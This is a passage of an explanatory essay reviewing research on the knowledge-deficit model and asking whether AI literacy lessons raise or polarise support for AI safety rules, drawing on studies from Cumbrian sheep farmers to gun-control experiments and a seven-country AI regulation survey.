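# Does teaching AI literacy in schools raise or polarise support for AI safety rules?

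## What does the knowledge-deficit model predict about AI lessons?

According to the knowledge-deficit model, the public doubts science or expert advice because it lacks knowledge, so teaching will reduce that doubt. Researchers who study how the public relates to science have debated the model since the late 1980s. The debate now matters for schools because countries are introducing lessons about artificial intelligence (AI) while their governments decide how strictly to regulate it. If the model holds for AI, lessons should move the opinions of pupils of every background in the same direction. Its critics think knowledge may instead leave opinions unchanged or widen existing disagreements.

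AI literacy means knowing what AI systems are, roughly how they work, where they fail and how to use and judge them. Official definitions are broader. On 18 June 2026 the European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, presented a framework for primary and secondary schools. In the Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*, AI literacy covers technical knowledge, skills and "future-ready attitudes". The definition in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers the ability to deploy AI in an informed way and awareness of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces this definition on its guidance page, *AI literacy*.

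AI safety rules are laws or binding standards meant to prevent harm from AI, ranging from transparency duties and audits to limits or bans on some systems. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act combines requirements for high-risk systems, transparency rules, rules for general-purpose models and rules on enforcement. A pupil can want labels on AI-made pictures and still oppose any ban, so a question about "AI regulation" in general doesn't show which rules the pupil supports. More support for rules is an outcome to measure, not the right answer that a good lesson ought to produce.

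### Where the model came from

Most histories of the knowledge-deficit model begin with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, which appointed a group under the geneticist Walter Bodmer in April 1983. In *The Public Understanding of Science* (1985), the group argued that better public understanding of science would make the country more prosperous, improve decisions and enrich private lives. It warned that hostility or indifference to science weakened British industry. It looked mainly to schools and asked for a broad science education for every pupil up to age 16.

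The group also drew on American survey figures from 1982. Among the fifth of respondents who were most interested in science and knew most about it, 90% thought that the benefits of research had outweighed the harms, compared with 66% of the least attentive 60% of the sample. The survey sorted people by interest and knowledge together, and people who like science have more reason to learn about it, so the difference may not be an effect of knowledge.

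Nerlich (2017), in *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, searched the report by Bodmer's group for the model and found no endorsement of it. The group wrote that wider understanding "will not automatically lead to a consensus", and it hoped for better-informed decisions rather than "right" ones. A colleague later pointed Nerlich to a passage that comes closer, in which the group noted that people who knew less science gave less support to basic research, and concluded that someone should explain to them what basic research is for. Nerlich traced the name "deficit model" to a draft by the sociologist Brian Wynne for a workshop in Lancaster in May 1988. She also found two claims under that name. One is that the public has nothing of its own to contribute. The other, which is the only one that yields a prediction about lessons, is that people who learn more will accept more.

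The Bodmer report led to a research programme that measured what the public knew about science. *The public understanding of science* (Durant, Evans and Thomas, 1989) reported results for Britain and the United States. The 1988 British survey included a quiz that asked whether the Sun goes round the Earth, whether insects have eight legs and whether boiling makes radioactive milk safe, as Jane Gregory recounts in an article for SciDev.Net. The average adult got about 11 of 20 questions right, and Americans did about as well, according to Ziman (1991), in *Public Understanding of Science*. John Ziman, a physicist who had sat on Bodmer's group, found this ignorance distressing, but he concluded that a simple "deficit" model could not account for the programme's findings. These included only a weak link between what people understood and how they felt about science in general. Later surveys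 and experiments have tested that link much more closely.

One project in the programme studied pupils aged 11 to 16. Their knowledge of science was a poor predictor of whether they wanted a scientific job, while their attitudes to science correlated with their parents' encouragement. The pupils are the right age group, but the findings are correlations about careers and science in general, so they cannot show how a lesson would affect anyone's views on regulation.

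Bauer, Allum and Miller (2007), in *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research*, divide the history of research on public understanding of science by what experts thought was missing. From the 1960s, experts thought the public lacked knowledge, and after 1985 they thought it lacked a positive attitude. From the 1990s, discussion turned to a lack of trust, and much of the blame moved from the public to the experts. Bauer and colleagues also point out a flaw in an influential American definition of scientific literacy, by the political scientist Jon D. Miller, which included an appreciation of the good that science does. Under that definition nobody can be both literate and hostile to science, so a link between literacy and approval is partly a result of the definition itself.

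The same mistake is easy to make with AI literacy, because the European Commission's definition includes attitudes as well as knowledge. If a test gives pupils marks for feeling confident about AI, a finding that "literate" pupils like AI won't show what effect knowledge has. The school framework does not equate literacy with approval, however. Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, stresses that pupils should learn when not to use AI, and that refusing it can be an informed choice. It is safest to rely on tested knowledge, measured by questions with right and wrong answers, and to keep it separate from attitudes and from self-rated knowledge (how much people say they know).

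### Wynne and the sheep farmers

The best-known objection to the model comes from the hill farms of Cumbria in northern England. In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the British uplands. Scientists and politicians at first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. Its scientists were confident that three weeks would be enough, but when that time was up the government extended the ban indefinitely.

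Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) drew on long interviews with the farmers. He explains that the scientists were mistaken because they based their model on observations of alkaline clay, which binds caesium so that plants cannot take it up. The Cumbrian fells have acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile, so the grass took it up again and the lambs ate it again. Farmers who had followed the advice to keep their lambs until the contamination fell lost their compensation because they had not sold in time.

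Scientists also tested whether spreading bentonite, a mineral, on the ground would bind the caesium, by fencing sheep into plots with different doses. The farmers told them that hill sheep are used to open fell and lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the trial. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly gave up the experiment for the reason the farmers had given. This happened near the Sellafield nuclear complex, where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread caesium over much the same land and the authorities had kept much about the fire secret.

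In Wynne's reading, the farmers judged the experts by whether their predictions came true, whether they admitted errors, whose interests they served and whether they considered what farmers knew. He thought ignorance had little to do with the farmers' distrust. When the experts gave advice that ignored differences between valleys, they also slighted the farmers as specialists. If this argument applies to AI lessons, the same lesson can have different effects on pupils who trust the school, ministry or company behind it and on pupils who do not. If a lesson promises too much certainty, pupils may also have less trust later in the people who wrote it.

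The Cumbrian case is hard to generalise from, because the experts there were wrong and the local history was unusual. Wynne gave nobody a knowledge test and had no comparison group, so his study shows that distrust can be justified, but not how often it is. A review in Times Higher Education, *Woolly thinking in the field*, questioned whether the talk of social identities explained much. Collins and Evans, who re-examined the case while arguing for a "third wave" of science studies, warned against dissolving the boundary between experts and the public. Their warning matters here because the farmers knew more about sheep and fells than the scientists did, and pupils have less expertise of that kind in AI. The European Commission reports that 68% of teenagers already use AI, so pupils may well know how their friends use chatbots, but few know more than engineers about how the systems fail.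 Wynne's point about trust therefore applies to AI lessons more easily than his point about local knowledge.

A UK House of Lords committee criticised the deficit model in 2000. In *The lure of rationality*, Simis, Madden and colleagues (2016) asked why the model still persisted.

### Why the prediction for AI is ambiguous

The model predicts that people who know more about a technology will like it more ("the more you know, the more you love it", in the phrase Bauer and colleagues use). It also predicts that a knowledgeable public will agree with the experts. When experts favour a technology, both predictions imply less opposition. The predictions can differ for AI, because some of the people who know the technology best are asking for rules.

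If learning how a chatbot produces its answers and what it is good for makes pupils approve of the technology, they may see less to fear and want fewer rules. If it makes them agree with experts who call for regulation, they will want more. Pupils who approve of AI may still want rules, just as people who enjoy flying are usually glad that somebody inspects the aircraft. Some educators hope that pupils will engage with governance. *AI Literacy for All* (2024), a curriculum proposal, presents an informed public as essential to debates on AI policy and to pressing for AI that serves the public interest. That position leans towards more demand for rules but doesn't name any specific ones.

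Ziman's summary of the British survey contains an early hint that both effects are possible. Adults who understood more science gave more support to obviously useful research, such as the development of more powerful computers, but less to morally contentious research, such as work on human embryos. AI belongs in both categories, so a lesson about AI in medical diagnosis and one about police use of face recognition could teach equally accurate facts and move opinion in opposite directions.

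The experts also disagree with one another. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks, yet in 2024 Bengio supported and LeCun opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of the largest AI models. A pupil who wants to agree with the experts can't tell from this which side to take. Ziman thought that open conflict between experts inevitably lowers the standing of scientific knowledge in public debates. It also leaves room for motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether it suits one's identity or existing views, because each pupil can pick the expert who takes the side they already favour.

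Knowledge is only one thing that a lesson may change. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of survey answers from countries including Brazil, China and Germany, treats knowledge of AI, perceived risk from AI, and trust in government and in technology firms as separate predictors of support for regulation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which models a German survey from 2023, adds political orientation and exposure to information. A teacher who explains how often an AI system errs may raise both knowledge and perceived risk, and a study that records only the change in support cannot show which of them caused it.

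### Three meanings of "polarise"

In 2026 the Royal Society returned to Bodmer's subject, the public understanding of science, and described the British public as "very polarised" about the benefits and risks of AI, without defining the word. "Polarised" has at least three meanings, and whether a lesson counts as polarising can depend on which one is used.

Polarisation between groups is growth in the gap between the average support of two named groups, such as supporters of two parties. Extremity is how far one person's answer lies from the middle of the scale, in either direction. Spread is how widely answers scatter around their average, regardless of group. Bauer and colleagues' finding that attitudes vary more among people who know more science is about spread. It is equally consistent with a growing gap between left and right and with a growing variety of opinion inside each camp.

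For groups, a short formula states the test:

S = a + bK + cG + d(K×G)

S is support for a given AI safety rule, say on a scale from 0 to 100. K is knowledge, here 0 before the lessons and 1 after. G is the group, either 0 or 1. Before the lessons, support is a in group 0 and a + c in group 1, so the gap is c. The lessons change support by b in group 0 and by b + d in group 1, so the gap becomes c + d.

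If the relevant experts want the rule, the deficit model predicts b > 0 and d = 0, meaning that everybody learns and everybody's support rises by the same amount. If knowledge instead makes people approve of the technology and so want rules less, b is negative but d is still zero. The ambiguity over AI therefore affects only the direction of the average effect. The critics expect groups to respond differently, which would make d nonzero.

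Knowledge polarises when d has the same sign as c, because the lessons then widen the existing gap. Which group is labelled 1 doesn't matter, because swapping the labels reverses both signs. When the signs differ, the gap shrinks, except in the unusual case where d is more than twice the size of c, and the groups swap positions and end up further apart than they started.

If two groups of equal size start with support of 70 and 50, then a = 50 (the lower group's starting support) and c = 20 (the starting gap). The deficit model predicts a result such as 80 and 60 after lessons, where b, the change in the lower group, is 10 and d, the change in the gap, is 0. If the groups instead end at 80 and 40, then b = −10 and d = 20, so the average is unchanged and the gap has doubled. If they end at 80 and 52, then b = 2 and d = 8, and lessons have both raised support and polarised it.

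The table adds the other two meanings. In every row but the last, each pupil is assumed, for simplicity, to answer exactly at the group's average. In the last row, half of each group moves up by 10 and the other half moves down by 10.

| Outcome | Group averages | Overall average | Gap | Mean distance from 50 | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before lessons | 70 and 50 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
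| Raised | 80 and 60 | 70 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Polarised, same average | 80 and 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Raised and polarised | 80 and 52 | 66 | 28 | 16 | 14 |
| Split inside each group | 70 and 50 | 60 | 20 | 15 | 14 |

Extremity doubles whether both groups move up together or move apart, so a study that reports only "stronger opinions" after AI lessons cannot show whether pupils are splitting into opposing camps. If a study reports only spread, it could not distinguish the last two rows.

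If K is the knowledge that people happen to have, as in an ordinary survey, then b and d describe differences between people who know more and people who know less, and those people will differ in other ways too. The coefficients measure the effect of teaching only if something other than the pupils' own interest decided who had the lessons. The gap may also narrow just because a group that starts at 95 on the scale has almost no room to rise. G could stand for trust, which would be a rough way to put Wynne's objection into numbers. He would not have accepted it as a full translation, because in his account trust grows out of relationships and changes with them, rather than being a fixed property of a person.

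### When "don't know" answers disappear

Many people asked about AI rules have no settled view, and teaching may give them one. Suppose that before the lessons 40% of pupils favour a rule, 20% oppose it and 40% are unsure. Afterwards 60% favour it, 30% oppose it and 10% are unsure. Supporters outnumber opponents 2 to 1 both before and after the lessons. But support has risen by 20 points, which looks like success for the deficit model, and opposition has risen by half, which looks like a backlash.

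Researchers' findings can depend on how they score unsure pupils. If they leave these pupils out and count support as 100 and opposition as 0, the average is 67 both before and after the lessons, so the lessons appear to have no effect. If they count unsure pupils as 50, the average rises from 60 to 65 and the standard deviation from 37 to 45, so the same lessons appear to raise support and make opinions more spread out.

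A gap between groups can appear or vanish in the same way. In an invented example, 60% of the boys in a school are for the rules, 30% are against and 10% are unsure before any lessons, while the girls' figures are 40%, 20% and 40%. If unsure answers are scored as 50, the boys average 65 and the girls 60. If lessons bring the girls to the boys' figures, the gap closes, even though supporters outnumbered opponents two to one in both groups from the start. The numbers are made up, but Bauer and colleagues note that women seem more likely than men to say they do not know in surveys of scientific knowledge.

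Bauer and colleagues give a reason to expect this pattern. They write that attitude researchers have found that knowledge affects whether people have an attitude more than whether it is positive or negative, and that attitudes based on knowledge resist change better. Teaching would then ordinarily increase firm opinions on both sides. Wynne warns that an attitude survey could easily have recorded the farmers he studied as "don't knows", when they held detailed and conflicting views and had reasons for not airing them, such as relatives who worked at Sellafield. Some pupils who tick "unsure" may be in the same position.

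"Don't know" answers also distort K, the knowledge term in the formula. The long-running American survey series published by NCSES, the US government's statistics office for science and engineering, counts them as incorrect, so a pupil who answers "don't know" to four true-or-false questions gets no marks for them. If a lesson only makes the pupil willing to guess, the score goes up by two on average, and K rises even though the pupil has learned nothing.

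## Does knowing more science make people agree or divide?

Researchers have tested the knowledge-deficit model on many subjects other than AI, from nuclear power to gun control. On average, people who know more science view science slightly more favourably. On the few subjects that political or religious groups dispute, better-educated people also disagree with one another more than less-educated people do. Nearly all the evidence comes from adults, so any conclusion about pupils is an inference.

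### The average link

Evans and Durant (1995), in *The relationship between knowledge and attitudes in the public understanding of science*, compared knowledge of science with approval of it in a national sample of more than 2,000 people in Britain. A person's attitude to science in general was a poor guide to their attitude to any particular field. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) note in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* that knowledge had a weak positive link with approval of science in general and a negative link with approval of human embryo research, which matched Ziman's earlier findings.

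Allum and colleagues measured the link in 40 countries. Published results tend to overstate effects, so they used the raw data from 193 national surveys, most of them from the 1990s and early 2000s. Each survey had a factual quiz and some questions about attitudes. The researchers estimated how closely the two were related after allowing for age, sex and education, then averaged the resulting 499 estimates. The average was 0.08. A person whose quiz score is one standard deviation above the mean, which is higher than about five people in six, has on average an attitude only 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. On a bell curve, that is the difference between the 50th and the 53rd percentile of approval. The link is small but robust. When the researchers added 200 hypothetical results of zero, the average fell only to 0.05.

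The link between general scientific knowledge and attitudes to science varied widely by subject. It was 0.14 for approval of science as a whole, roughly zero for approval of genetically modified (GM) food, and slightly negative for attitudes to environmental science. The negative link is less surprising given that one of the survey statements was that modern science will solve environmental problems "with little change to our way of life", which a well-informed person has good reason to disagree with.

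The kind of knowledge also mattered. When the quiz covered genes and biology, the link with approval of GM food rose to about 0.07. If AI works the same way, knowledge of AI should predict attitudes to AI better than general science knowledge does. But these scales measured approval or fear of a field, not support for rules on it.

Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, extended the comparison to 149,014 people aged 15 or over in 144 countries. People who scored higher on science literacy thought better of science in every country except Morocco, and the overall link was 0.16. However, the literacy measure was crude, because two of its three questions did not really test knowledge. One asked people how well they had understood a definition of science that the interviewer had just read out, and the other asked whether they had ever heard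 of a vaccine. People who rated their own knowledge higher also thought better of science, and this link shrank but did not disappear when the researchers took literacy into account.

### Where information or education widens the gap

Surveys like these cannot separate cause from effect. Researchers had a chance to do so with nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. In 2006 most Americans had heard little or nothing about it, but those who said they knew something about it mostly liked it. Some commentators expected everyone else to like it too as they learned more.

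Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested this on about 1,850 American adults. Everyone read a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. About 350 of them also read two short paragraphs, one listing possible benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing and cheaper energy, and the other listing possible dangers, such as harm to people who breathe the particles in. Everyone then judged, on a four-point scale, whether the risks or the benefits would be greater.

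The researchers had also asked 30 questions about how society should be organised. They expected people who favour free markets and established authority ("hierarchical individualists") to play down the dangers of technology, because taking them seriously would justify restraints on business. They expected people who favour equality and collective responsibility ("egalitarian communitarians") to take the dangers more seriously. As expected, the two paragraphs led the first group to see more benefit and the second to see more risk, compared with people who had read only the definition. Kahan and colleagues also concluded that familiarity had not caused approval, because people with pro-technology values were more likely both to have heard of nanotechnology and to like it. The study later appeared in a scientific journal as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

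Because this was an experiment, we know the reading caused the split, but it's less clear that knowledge did. Nobody tested what the readers had learned, and the paragraphs mostly described possibilities and concerns, which gave readers few facts to weigh and left much room to judge by their values. A lesson that lists people's hopes and fears about AI may resemble this experiment more closely than a lesson on how a chatbot produces its answers.

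The best-known evidence of division comes from climate change. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested 1,540 American adults on scientific knowledge and reasoning with numbers, and asked them how serious a risk climate change was. The deficit model predicts that high scorers will worry more, since most climate scientists do. Overall, they worried very slightly less (the correlation with scientific knowledge was −0.05). But concern rose with the scores among egalitarian communitarians and fell among hierarchical individualists, so the gap between the two groups was widest among the highest scorers.

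Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, examined how far this pattern extends beyond climate change. They used 2006 and 2010 data from the General Social Survey, a large national survey of American adults. They measured people's highest level of education, whether they had taken science courses at both school and college, and their score on an 11-point science quiz. For each of six issues, they tested whether liberals and conservatives differed more among people who ranked higher on each measure. In the table, a gap counts as wider only if a result that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

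| Issue | People in the analysis | Wider political gap with more general education? | With more science education? | With a higher quiz score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government funding of stem cell research | 985 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Big Bang | 2,058 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human evolution | 2,058 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Concern about climate change | 141 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Risks and benefits of nanotechnology | 832 | No | No | No |
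| Willingness to eat GM food | 835 | No | No | No |

The gap between religious fundamentalists and religious liberals also widened with general education on the first three issues, but not on the others. The effects ranged from slight to fairly large. On stem cells, the increase in division with quiz scores explained about 2% of the variation that the other predictors did not. On climate change the figure was about 10%, though only 141 people had answered all the relevant questions.

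Nanotechnology and GM food were also controversial, but Americans had not divided over them by party. Drummond and Fischhoff speculate that educated people are more likely to know when their side has taken a position, and so what people like them are supposed to think. If so, the gap widens partly because educated people know more about politics. The survey offers some support for this. Scores on a short quiz about the polar regions, a subject closer to climate change than general science is, were unrelated to how divided people were about the climate. If AI lessons work in the same way, they will divide pupils more after political parties have taken clear sides on AI than before.

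Some of the survey questions were poor measures of opinion. The evolution question gave people no way to separate what scientists think from what they themselves believe, so a well-educated creationist who knew the textbook answer might still have rejected it. The stem cell question combined two issues: whether the research was worthwhile and whether the government should pay for it. It was also the only one of the six that was close to a question about public policy, and it concerned funding, which is very different from regulation.

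The American pattern does not appear everywhere. *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians* compared politicians and citizens in eight countries and found a strong left-right divide over whether humans cause climate change, but education made very little difference. The United States is among the most polarised countries on the climate, according to *Sampling and processing of climate change information and disinformation*, and attitudes tend to stay more stable in countries where parties have not tied an issue to political identity.

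### Motivated reasoning and its rival

The usual explanation for these widening gaps is motivated reasoning, which begins when an issue becomes a sign of which group a person belongs to. People reading about the issue then want both to get the facts right and to reach the conclusion that suits their side. *From political to democratic sophistication* calls these accuracy goals and directional goals. When the directional goal is stronger, readers seek out and easily accept evidence that supports their side, but look for flaws in evidence that doesn't. Supporters and opponents can then read the same mixed evidence and both become more certain. On this account, knowledge widens the gap because well-informed readers know more that they can use to argue against unwelcome evidence.

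A study of violent video games shows why researchers need to check each of these steps separately. In *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Greitemeyer (2014) gave 662 university students summaries of two invented studies. One found that such games increase aggression, and the other found no effect. Students who already believed in the effect rated the first study 4.7 out of 7 for quality and the second 3.2. Sceptics rated the first 3.4 and the second 4.2. After reading the summaries, both groups reported, on average, that they had become slightly surer of their original view.

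The students' actual answers had moved the other way. On a scale from −5 to +5, believers went from 2.4 to 2.0 and sceptics from −1.0 to −0.7, so the gap between them shrank by about a fifth. Some of that shift may be a statistical artefact, because people grouped by an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time, and the study had no comparison group to check for this. Even so, the students judged the evidence in a biased way without moving apart. The most famous experiment of this kind, on the death penalty, only asked people how they thought their views had changed. A school study that asked pupils whether lessons had strengthened their opinions could also mistake perceived change for real change.

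The evidence that knowledge increases bias is also mixed. *From political to democratic sophistication* cites research in which politically knowledgeable people were especially prone to motivated reasoning. But *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* found only weak and inconsistent links between bias and either political knowledge or education. It measured bias as how much individuals favoured evidence for their own side on climate change and on migration and national security.

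Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) raise a more basic objection in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. Supporters of different parties differ in what they already believe and whom they trust, as well as in what they would like to be true. If they react differently to the same information, their prior beliefs may be the reason, and comparing their reactions alone cannot rule this out.

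Suppose Ann thinks there is a 50% chance that a technology is dangerous, and Ben thinks there is a 10% chance. Both read a report of danger, and both think that such a report is three times as likely if the technology is dangerous as if it is safe. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for revising beliefs, each should multiply their odds of danger by three:

Ann: 1:1 becomes 3:1, or 75%

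Ben: 1:9 becomes 3:9, or 25%

Both have moved towards the report, and neither has reasoned badly, yet the gap between them has grown from 40 percentage points to 50. If they differ enough in how far they trust the source, they can even move in opposite directions. Suppose Ann and Ben both start by putting the chance that a technology is dangerous at 50%. Ann thinks the source reports danger for 90% of dangerous technologies and 10% of safe ones. Ben thinks the source usually gets things backwards, and reports danger for 30% of dangerous technologies and 70% of safe ones. After the source reports danger, Ann puts the chance at 90% and Ben puts it at 30%.

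Something like this may happen with climate change. *Bayes Factor vs. Posterior Predictive Model Assessment* summarises work by Cook and Lewandowsky, who found that scientific information strengthened liberals' belief in climate change and weakened conservatives'. They attributed the conservatives' reaction to distrust. People who think scientists faked the evidence take the supposed need for fraud as a reason to doubt the scientists' claims.

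Trust does not explain everything, though. The UCLA Anderson Review, a business school's research magazine, describes a study in which Lilley and Wheaton questioned 2,000 volunteers about issues such as gun control, climate change and racial bias in policing. The researchers suspected that earlier studies had mistaken reasonable distrust for bias. But many volunteers kept their original belief even when the facts came from a source they trusted.

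The widening gap alone is compatible with either explanation, but the two have different practical consequences for AI lessons. If pupils diverge because they distrust the source of a lesson, a source that both sides trust should bring them closer together. Changing the source will help less if they diverge because they want their own side to be right.

### Paying people to learn about gun control

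To measure the effect of knowledge, researchers have to teach it to some people and not to others. Stagnaro and Amsalem (2025), in *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization*, did this for gun control, one of the most divisive issues in American politics. In September 2021 they randomly assigned 1,011 adults to one of two online training sessions. One group studied many facts about gun control, some favouring supporters and some favouring opponents, while the other studied facts on a neutral subject. Everyone could earn a small bonus for correctly answering questions about the material. In October the researchers invited the participants to another survey without telling them it was connected to the first, and 881 took part.

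The table shows estimates from the supplement to *Factual Knowledge Can Reduce Attitude Polarization* for people who completed the whole session. The main measures compared each person's answers with the side they started on, so a positive number means movement towards the other side. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that far from zero if the facts had no effect.

| Outcome | Straight after the session | One month later |
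|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about gun control | 19 percentage points more (p < 0.001) | 6 points more (p < 0.001) |
| Position on increasing gun control, in scale points | 0.15 towards the other side (p = 0.086) | 0.27 towards the other side (p = 0.008) |
| Which side the evidence favours | Odds of a answer closer to the other side up 44% (p = 0.005) | Up 22% (p = 0.154) |
| What the evidence implies for policy | Odds up 30% (p = 0.034) | Up 5% (p = 0.736) |
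| Wish to keep a distance from the other side | No change (p = 0.985) | No clear change (p = 0.650) |

Within a month, people forgot roughly two thirds of what they had learned, and their judgements about the evidence moved back towards their earlier views. Their positions on gun control did not move back, and the estimated change was larger after a month than on the first day. It was still modest, at about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". Learning did not improve how people felt about those who disagreed with them.

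Whether opinions became more moderate depends on how "moderate" is defined. In a second analysis, Stagnaro and Amsalem measured how extreme people's opinions were, and on the gun control question this barely changed, either immediately (p = 0.333) or after a month (p = 0.911). One weakness of this measure is that it counts a person who moves from mild opposition to equally mild support as unchanged. It also includes people who started in the middle and could only become more extreme. The safest reading is that the facts moved people towards the other side without making the typical answer on policy less extreme.

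Supporters and opponents of gun control moved towards each other on the policy question, although neither group's shift was statistically significant on its own. On the question of which side the evidence favours, people with a college degree moved towards the other side much more than people without one, which is the opposite of what motivated reasoning would suggest.

An ordinary survey on a closely related subject found a very different result from this one. *In the eye of the beholder*, a study of 1,125 American adults, found that liberals and conservatives disagreed more about the use of guns for self-defence if they were more educated. A survey can produce that pattern even if learning facts brings people together. In the published exchange with the reviewers of *Factual Knowledge can reduce Attitude Polarization*, one reviewer suggested that people who become interested in politics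 may learn more and also take firmer positions, without the first causing the second, or that knowledgeable people may choose to read more from their own side. Random assignment rules out both explanations, because neither interest nor reading habits decided who got the facts. A correlation between education and division is therefore weak evidence that an AI lesson would divide a class, however large the survey.

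The balance of the material probably mattered. Stagnaro and Amsalem found that people who learned facts supporting the other side tended to move towards it on the two questions about evidence, while people who learned facts supporting their own side tended to move away from the other side on all three opinion questions. This part of the analysis is weaker than the rest because people were randomly assigned to see the facts, but not to remember particular ones. Still, it suggests that a lesson which taught only the dangers of AI, or only its benefits, could widen a gap that a balanced lesson would narrow.

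The payment drew the sharpest criticism. A reviewer argued that it gave participants a reason to be accurate that they wouldn't normally have, and at first advised against publication. Stagnaro replied that both groups had received the same incentive, so it could not explain the difference between them, and that nobody was paid for their opinions. The reviewer accepted this. The same facts might still have had no effect on people with no reason to learn them. Pupils have a reason if they will be tested, so a classroom may be closer to this experiment than everyday news reading is, but nobody has shown that marks have the same effect as money.

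The sample also left out people who might have reacted differently. According to Stagnaro's *Reporting Summary*, 1,673 people entered the study, but 632 did not reach the training because they were using a phone, did not want to do that much work, or supported neither main party. Those who remained were American partisans with a median age of 43 who were willing to do a session of up to 25 minutes. They also studied an old dispute on which the researchers could find verifiable facts for each side. Much of the argument about AI concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so such facts may be harder to find. The tone of a debate may also matter. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* reports a survey experiment that found what its title says.

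Stagnaro and Amsalem's gun control experiment and the nanotechnology experiment had opposite results, although both gave people balanced information. Several differences could explain this. The gun control participants already had strong views, studied many verified facts and had to remember them. The nanotechnology participants had hardly thought about the subject and read two paragraphs on possible benefits and dangers. AI lessons could resemble either experiment, since many pupils have no settled view on AI rules but may spend weeks studying the subject. No experiment has yet varied these conditions one at a time.

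### Opponents who think they know the most

A lesson can also change how much people think they know. As an alternative to motivated reasoning, Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that if education raises people's confidence faster than their knowledge, educated people will take stronger positions even without wanting to defend their side.

For *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most* (2019), Fernbach, Light and colleagues asked a representative sample of American adults how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they thought they understood it, then quizzed them on science and genetics. People who opposed GM food more strongly tended to score lower on the quiz but rate their own understanding higher. The researchers found similar results in a second study covering the United States, France and Germany, and in another on gene therapy. They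 did not find the pattern for climate change.

In *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues* (2022), Light, Fernbach and colleagues extended the comparison to COVID-19 measures and seven issues on which scientists largely agree, including vaccination, nuclear power and evolution. Overall, the people most opposed to the scientific consensus again scored lowest on knowledge and rated their own knowledge highest.

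These findings support the deficit model more than the climate studies do, because the people who most resist the experts do know less. They also show a difficulty for teaching, since people who believe they already understand a subject have little reason to learn about it. The studies are correlational, however, so people may rate their knowledge highly because they hold strong opinions, rather than the other way round. Drummond and Fischhoff also found that the political gap widened on climate change but not on GM food. Overconfidence may therefore matter most on subjects where parties have not yet told their supporters what to think.

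The result is harder to apply to AI rules because it depends on a scientific consensus. Scientists broadly agree that approved GM foods are safe to eat, but there is no such agreement on AI regulation, so a pupil with strong views for or against a rule does not contradict settled science. Researchers could still compare how much pupils know about AI with how much they think they know, and test whether lessons narrow the gap or only make them think they know more.

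## Do adults who know more about AI want more regulation?

In a large seven-country survey, adults who knew more about AI were slightly more likely to want it regulated. This fits the version of the knowledge-deficit model in which informed people side with the experts who call for rules. But the survey compared people who already differed in knowledge, and its knowledge test was very short. Nearly all participants in the studies below were adults.

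### The seven-country survey

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked how far people agreed that "AI requires regulation", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average answer was 5.28. National averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China, all above the scale's midpoint of 4.

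At the end of the survey, people had to identify an application of AI (face recognition that unlocks a phone), a company known for developing it (Anthropic) and a feared consequence of it (deepfake videos). About 23% got all three right. Their support for regulation was 0.26 points higher than that of people who got at least one wrong (95% confidence interval about 0.17 to 0.35).

That estimate compares people who were alike in country, age, gender, education, income, occupation, political ideology, trust and how risky they thought AI was. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about a sixth of a standard deviation. The table shows this estimate alongside others from the same analysis.

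| Comparison | Difference in support, in points on the 7-point scale |
|---|---|
| All three answers right, rather than two or fewer | +0.26 |
| University degree, rather than lower secondary school or less | +0.66 |
| High income, rather than low | +0.62 |
| Aged 65 or over, rather than 18 to 34 | +0.60 |
| Sees AI as more of a risk, rather than more of an opportunity | +0.63 |
| Sees AI as neither, rather than more of an opportunity | −0.21 |

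Lundgren and Tallberg also ran the analysis with support coded as either agreeing or not agreeing. The odds of agreeing were 67% higher among people with three right answers, which would raise agreement from 70% to about 80%. Neither analysis was in the plan they registered in advance, so the result needs repeating.

Three questions can't measure AI literacy, and these leave out how AI systems learn from data, why they make mistakes and how to check their answers. The Anthropic question mostly tests whether people follow technology or business news. Its wrong options were a shipping company, a mining company and an insurer, so anyone who recognised those could find the answer by elimination. The deepfake question is about a danger, and people who have heard of a danger have more reason to want rules. Part of the link may therefore come from the choice of questions, much as Miller's definition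 of scientific literacy included approval of science.

The survey also revealed one answer, because before the quiz everyone read a paragraph that mentioned facial recognition as a use of AI in policing. The scoring puts people with two right answers in the same group as people with none.

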